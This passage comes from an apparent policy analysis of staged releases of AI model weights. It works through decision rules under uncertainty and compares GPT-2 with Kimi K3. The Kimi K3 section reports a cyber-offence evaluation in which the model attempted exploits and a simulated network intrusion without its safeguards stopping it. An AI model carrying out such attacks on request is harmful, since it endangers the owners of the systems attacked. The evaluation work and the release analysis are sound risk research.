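By the rule of three, a model that fails all 41 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 7%. If Kimi K3's rate were that high, an attacker who tried it on ten such flaws would have about an even chance of getting at least one full exploit.

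Even this bound applies only to similar tasks attempted in a similar way. All 41 flaws are in one piece of software and may be hard for the same reason, which would make them weaker evidence than 41 unrelated tasks. The result also doesn't show how well the model would attack a hospital's equipment, or what it could do after further training on hacking. Such training barely helped OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the same may not be true of a much larger model.

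The test is much better evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind the leaders. A model that succeeded on half of such flaws would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing on all 41.

The network test is less precise because it had only ten runs. Kimi K3 succeeded once, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, but one success shows that the attack is possible. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, so this conclusion doesn't extend to well-protected companies. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

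Press coverage focused on how far Kimi K3 trailed the best American models. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, compared Kimi K3's score of 32.2% on the exploit test with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. But the evaluators had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which members of the public can't do. This makes it the wrong comparison for judging what publishing Kimi K3's weights would add, at least for an attacker who can't get past a hosted model's safeguards.

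Such an attacker's best alternative was the strongest model already available to download, which for cyber skills was GLM-5.2. It scored 24% on the exploit test. Kimi K3 also got further through the simulated network than GLM-5.2. So publishing Kimi K3 increased what people could do with an open model, although the figures don't measure how much extra damage would follow.

### Whether any result could have changed the plan

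Moonshot hasn't said publicly that any test result would have made it hold back the weights, though it may have had private limits. If it had none, the evaluation had no value for the release decision under the method used earlier to value a stage, even if it was useful to everyone else.

Hosted use was also unlikely to reveal misuse in that time. Under the assumptions of the earlier monitoring example, with 10,000 users, eleven days without signs of misuse would lower a 10% probability of danger only to 9.8%. Kimi K3 surely had many more users than that, which would make misuse easier to detect, but Moonshot had announced the release date for the weights, so anyone planning an attack could wait less than two weeks and use them instead.

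The interval was too short for defenders as well. On 20 July, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quoted AISI's warning that defenders had "a short window to prepare" before today's best cyber capabilities might become available without the same safeguards. Clark had been OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 release and later co-founded Anthropic. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. At that rate, a serious flaw found with Kimi K3 on its first day would typically still have been unpatched when the weights came out.

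### After the weights came out

Kimi K3 looked somewhat more capable in later tests. For example, it solved parts of the harder security test that Irregular described. This doesn't contradict the July results, which the evaluators called preliminary. They had run only a selection of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

No serious attack seems to have been publicly traced to Kimi K3 so far. This is only slightly reassuring, because Moonshot has no logs from people who run the model on their own machines. If 1.5% of incidents were discovered and traced to the right model, as assumed earlier, 20 serious attacks would have a 74% chance of all going untraced.

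Few people could run Kimi K3 themselves when it came out, because it needs so many chips. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites it as a case where effective access begins only when someone has both the weights and the means to use them. The danger may therefore grow for some time after release, as more companies offer the model and hardware gets cheaper.

Moonshot handled the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, differently. When it introduced the model in October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and exercises. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the precautions. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

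This is a real change in policy, and it came before the weights' release, when it could still make a difference. The July evaluation may have contributed to it, but political pressure may have too. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

This time Moonshot also stated a release criterion, which is that it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed models count towards that frontier, so Moonshot could publish a model far better at hacking than any other open one, as long as some closed model was better still. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched a closed model, Claude Mythos 5. An attacker who couldn't get around a closed model's safeguards would have gained a great deal from a release that met Moonshot's criterion.

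### What each wait could have changed

| | GPT-2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Available to the public during the wait | Weights of smaller versions | Hosted access to the full model |
| Time from announcement to full weights | 264 days | 11 days |
| Results that might have changed the plan | Misuse or a partner's findings, with no stated threshold | None announced |
| Comparable open model before the full release | Yes, from late August | No, judging by cyber skills |

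OpenAI's delay could have made the most difference before the end of August. If people had used the 355-million-parameter version for a large disinformation campaign that spring, OpenAI could have kept the two larger versions private. This would have gained it at most the few months before another group published a copy. After that, OpenAI's choice affected little except the precedent it set.

Moonshot's choice mattered more, because nobody else had published an open model as capable at hacking. The company could have kept offering hosted access while it trained a version without the cyber material, as it did three months later. It could also have given the evaluators a private copy of the weights, so they could run their full set of tests and try fine-tuning the model for attacks.

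Moonshot could probably have spared the time for this. If Kimi K3's usefulness halved every six months, the 11-day delay lost at most 4% of its value, and less because people could already use the hosted version. Another month would have lost up to 11% of what remained. In the running example, the hosted stage is worthwhile if it loses no more than 23.7% of the model's value. But more testing of Kimi K3 would have been worth the loss only if Moonshot had been prepared to withhold the weights after a bad result. Moonshot would also have had to consider its rivals. If comparable open models arrived every 70 days on average, there was about a one-in-three chance that another company would publish one within the month.

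## When the probabilities and losses are disputed

Nobody has measured the chance that a particular model is dangerous, and the 10% in the running example is only an assumption. With a delay loss of 10%, the hosted stage was the best choice if that chance was between 6.2% and 32%. Raising the delay loss to 12% barely narrows the range, to between about 7% and 32%. The developer should publish now if the chance is below the range and withhold if it is above.

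People who disagree about the risk can therefore agree on what to do. Without a stage, someone who puts the chance of danger at 8% would publish, and someone who puts it at 30% would withhold. Running the stage is better for both, by 2.8 points for the first person and 5.7 for the second. They would also agree on how to respond to the result. After an alarm, both would withhold, because the first person's estimate would rise to 47%, above the 20% threshold. After a quiet stage, both would publish, because the second person's estimate would fall to 18%.

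They do need similar views on everything else. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the running example, which has a 10% chance of danger and a 12% delay loss.

| Input | Publish now | Run the stage | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger | below 7% | 7% to 32% | above 32% |
| Damage if dangerous | below 264 | 264 to 1,710 | above 1,710 |
| Dangerous models caught | below 28% | above 28% | never |
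| Harmless models that raise an alarm | above 15% | below 15% | never |
| Delay loss | above 23.7% | below 23.7% | never |

The estimate of the damage can vary by a factor of six without changing the choice, which helps because the damage is so hard to estimate. A dispute over whether monitoring catches 20% or 50% of dangerous models matters more, because the catch rate determines whether the stage is worth running.

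Some disagreements are too wide for this stage to resolve. For someone who puts the chance of danger at 1%, even a perfect test justifies a delay loss of at most 4%.

### What 2,048 combinations can show

Commey's comparison of four release policies covers 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, including how fast attackers find substitutes and how much harm casual misuse does. Controlled access, which keeps the weights private, was the best policy in 7.7% of cases when the inputs varied over narrow ranges, 18.3% over medium ranges and 32.3% over wide ones.

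These shares are not probabilities, because the combinations are spread evenly over ranges that Commey chose to illustrate competing effects, without data on which values are likely. The running example has the same problem. With the same model and evidence, the stage is best in 63% of cases when the chance of danger is spread evenly from 0% to 40%, but in only 25% when it is spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

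A share also counts a narrow win as much as a large one. Over the medium ranges, giving defenders the model first won in 642 combinations, but in 118 of them it won by less than 0.01 units. The median margin across all the combinations was 0.227 units. Some assumptions, including the discount rate, never varied.

The exercise is more useful for deciding what to measure. Over the medium ranges, controlled access came out best 2.5% of the time when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. Its share fell only from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of attackers' substitution rates. Measuring how many attackers a public release would newly enable might therefore settle more arguments than a better estimate of how quickly state agencies find substitutes, although these differences also depend on the chosen ranges. Commey lists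 both quantities among six that nobody has measured.

### Losses too large to average

The damage figure in the running example is an average over everything a dangerous model might do, and an unlikely catastrophe could account for most of it. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does a million points of damage. That adds 1,000 points to the average damage, bringing it to 1,400, and the stage is still the best choice. If the catastrophe does ten million points of damage, the average is 10,400 and the developer should withhold the weights without running the stage. The developer can't learn which figure is right by running a three-month stage.

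Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this problem arises whenever a catastrophe has no known limit. We estimate how widely outcomes vary from a finite number of observations, which include few or no extreme events, so we can't rule out that the true spread is much wider than it looks. Allowing for this gives a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probability of a disaster falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases. Each further loss also hurts more as people get closer to having nothing. In Weitzman's model, the hurt grows faster than the probability falls, which leads to what he called the dismal theorem: there is no limit to what people should give up today to secure a little more for that future.

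Capping the worst loss avoids the infinity, but the answer then depends on the cap. In one of Weitzman's examples, society faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If it values its survival at 1,000 times its consumption, it should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. At 100 times consumption, which is roughly what studies find for an individual life, the same formula gives 33%.

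In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) objected that extra income can be extremely valuable to a ruined society, but not infinitely so. He compared two distributions of future warming that both give about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 20°C is 1.7% under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.005% under the thin-tailed one, yet the thin-tailed one can justify more precaution. By his formulas, if the value of an extra unit of income stops rising once warming reaches 6°C, its expected value is 11.2 times today's with the thin tail and 9.0 times with the fat one, because the thin-tailed distribution makes moderate warming more likely. If the value keeps rising until 15°C, the figures are 13.0 with the thin tail and 17.0 with the fat one. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution is correct.

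*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) raises the objection that matters most for model weights. An extreme outcome can dominate the expected loss without affecting the choice if no available policy would prevent it. In the earlier example of a ten-million-point catastrophe, suppose there is a 95% chance that attackers would cause it with a substitute if the developer withheld its model. Withholding then prevents only 500 points of expected catastrophic damage instead of 10,000. The average damage that counts is 900, and the developer should run the stage.

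Withholding might also have disastrous outcomes. Commey mentions the political capture of whoever controls access, and failures that hit every user of a hosted service at once. Weitzman worried that his principle would freeze all progress if people took it literally, and he wanted to judge each risk separately. He was less worried about genetically modified crops than about the climate because natural selection has already tried countless genetic combinations, which gives some reason to expect that modified genes won't take over in the wild. Anyone who says that a release could cause unlimited harm should likewise explain why nothing known about the model, its users or its substitutes limits the harm. But a developer shouldn't treat a small probability as zero just because it is hard to estimate.

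Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether very rare events affect a decision, using the example of building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners first work out how far from the fault to allow building if they consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year. They then repeat the calculation with the threshold lowered to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. The rarest earthquakes matter to the rule only if the distance keeps growing as they are included. A developer can do the same with rarer and rarer catastrophes. If its choice keeps changing, it should say openly that the decision rests on a judgement about the worst case.

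### Precaution while waiting for evidence

The Rio Declaration on the environment says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, interpreted this to mean that the prospect of learning more calls for extra caution now. As described earlier, for a product whose harm builds up with use, this is true only if people are prudent enough.

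Better information will let people use the product more wisely later, which leaves them better off and less worried about using it now. But their later use will also vary more depending on what they learn, and a prudent person prepares for that by using less now. In a standard case where relative risk aversion (aversion to risks measured as a share of wealth) is the same at every level of wealth, the second effect is larger only if it is below 1. Published estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100.

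In one numerical example with risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of fairly good evidence cuts first-period consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 if people can't reduce the accumulated stock later. With risk aversion of 2, the value Weitzman uses in his numerical examples, the same prospect raises first-period consumption if people can reduce the stock later and has mixed effects if they can't. So an assumption that gives extreme losses great weight can also make the prospect of learning a reason for less caution today.

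A developer that cites the precautionary principle to justify a choice of degree, such as how many people to give hosted access, should therefore also say how risk-averse it is.

### Choosing without probabilities

If nobody can defend a figure for the chance of danger, decision-makers can use a rule that doesn't need one. Manski describes two in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. Under maximin, they choose the action whose worst possible outcome is best. Under minimax regret, they choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far an action falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances.

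| | If harmless | If dangerous | Largest regret | Expected value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 100 | −400 | 400 | 50 |
| Run the stage | 83.6 | −176 | 176 | 57.6 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Running the stage on a dangerous model yields −176 on average because the stage misses half of such models. The largest regret from withholding is the 100 points forfeited if the model is harmless, which is less than the largest regret from either other option. Both rules therefore lead to withholding, although running the stage has the highest expected value.

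If the stage caught more than 72% of dangerous models, its largest regret would fall below 100, and it would be the choice under minimax regret. Maximin would still require withholding the weights, because any stage that can miss a dangerous model might lead to a loss. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1951 that a rule like maximin can make any amount of evidence irrelevant. Minimax regret is less pessimistic, but Manski notes that in some problems it too can lead to choices that ignore the data.

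Neither rule takes into account how likely danger is. Both would withhold the model in the table even if the chance of danger were one in a million, as long as danger was listed as a possibility. The dispute therefore shifts from probabilities to which possibilities should be listed. Minimax regret also doesn't solve the problem of unlimited losses, because the largest regret is then unlimited too. *Climate Policy under Fat-Tailed Risk* dealt with this by using a high percentile of regret instead of the maximum. Its recommended carbon tax ranged from $100 to $170 per tonne of carbon, depending on the percentile.

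Minimax regret can also give a different answer when an option that nobody would choose is removed. Suppose the stage catches 75% of dangerous models. Its largest regret is 88, against 100 for withholding, so the developer should run it. Now suppose a regulator bans immediate publication, which the developer wasn't going to choose anyway. The best available result for a harmless model falls to 83.6, so the largest regret from withholding falls to 83.6 too. That is below the stage's 88, so the rule now favours withholding. Herman Chernoff raised this kind of objection in 1954. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such switches as a sign that the decision-maker finds the probabilities ambiguous, which explains the behaviour but may not reassure the developer.

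Expected value avoids these problems but requires a probability, and a figure like 10% can look precise even when somebody guessed it. Manski thinks that no rule for choosing among sensible options is optimal, though some are reasonable. For a release decision, expected value over a range of probabilities seems the most reasonable, since the developer only needs to decide whether the chance of danger is between 7% and 32%. Minimax regret is a useful second calculation because it shows here that the case for ever publishing depends on believing that danger is fairly unlikely, and the developer should have to defend that belief.

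### Convenient numbers and open-ended delays

A developer that wants to publish can choose inputs that favor publishing. If it puts the chance of danger at 6%, publishing now beats the stage by 2 points, but at 8% the stage is better by nearly 3. Small errors near the limit do little damage because the two options are almost equally good there. Large errors do more, and a developer that says 6% and publishes when the real chance is 15% loses almost 20 points.

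The developer can also decide what counts as an alarm after it sees the results. If it would find a reason to publish whatever the results, waiting only loses 6 points in the running example.

Those who want to restrict a release can do the same. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interested parties may exploit a lack of scientific evidence, and that governments can use precaution as a cover for protectionism. For instance, a company that sells hosted access has a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of a rival's open weights, while a company that publishes weights to undercut a rival's paid product has a reason to play down the danger of its own.

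A fixed precautionary rule might work better than case-by-case calculations, which are so easy to manipulate. Gollier and colleagues suggest that the precautionary principle may serve partly as a safeguard against opportunistic decision-makers whom society can't monitor well. But a fixed rule would also hold back releases that good evidence supports. Where possible, letting outsiders check the inputs to the calculations is a better remedy.

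Delays can also go on too long less deliberately, because at the end of a quiet stage somebody can always say that another three months would be safer. Four stages that each lose 12% of a release's remaining value lose about 40% in total. As calculated earlier, after one clean stage an independent repeat justifies a delay loss of at most 8%, so this developer shouldn't extend the stage just to watch for longer. To justify an extension, it needs a new question, such as whether the model becomes dangerous after hostile fine-tuning, and a test that could answer it.

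### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer might be a regulator, a company's board or an outside evaluator. The most useful document for any of them is one the developer wrote before the stage began. It should give the developer's estimates of the danger, the damage, the delay loss and the stage's error rates, with the evidence for each. It should also give the values at which the decision would change, as in the first table of this section, so that the reviewer can concentrate on the estimates close to those values instead of arguing over all of them.

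The document should state which results would stop the release, who can decide that they have occurred, and when the stage ends. A request for an extension should name the open question, the result that would change the decision, and the added loss from delay. A reviewer can also ask whether the developer uses the same estimate of danger elsewhere, such as when it buys insurance or calls for restrictions on its competitors.

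Commey would have the developer list each group the release affects and estimate that group's chance of getting the capability with and without the release. The developer should also say what changes would reopen the decision. Commey's examples include new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, and a failure to deploy promised protections. A reviewer should check for such changes again just before release.
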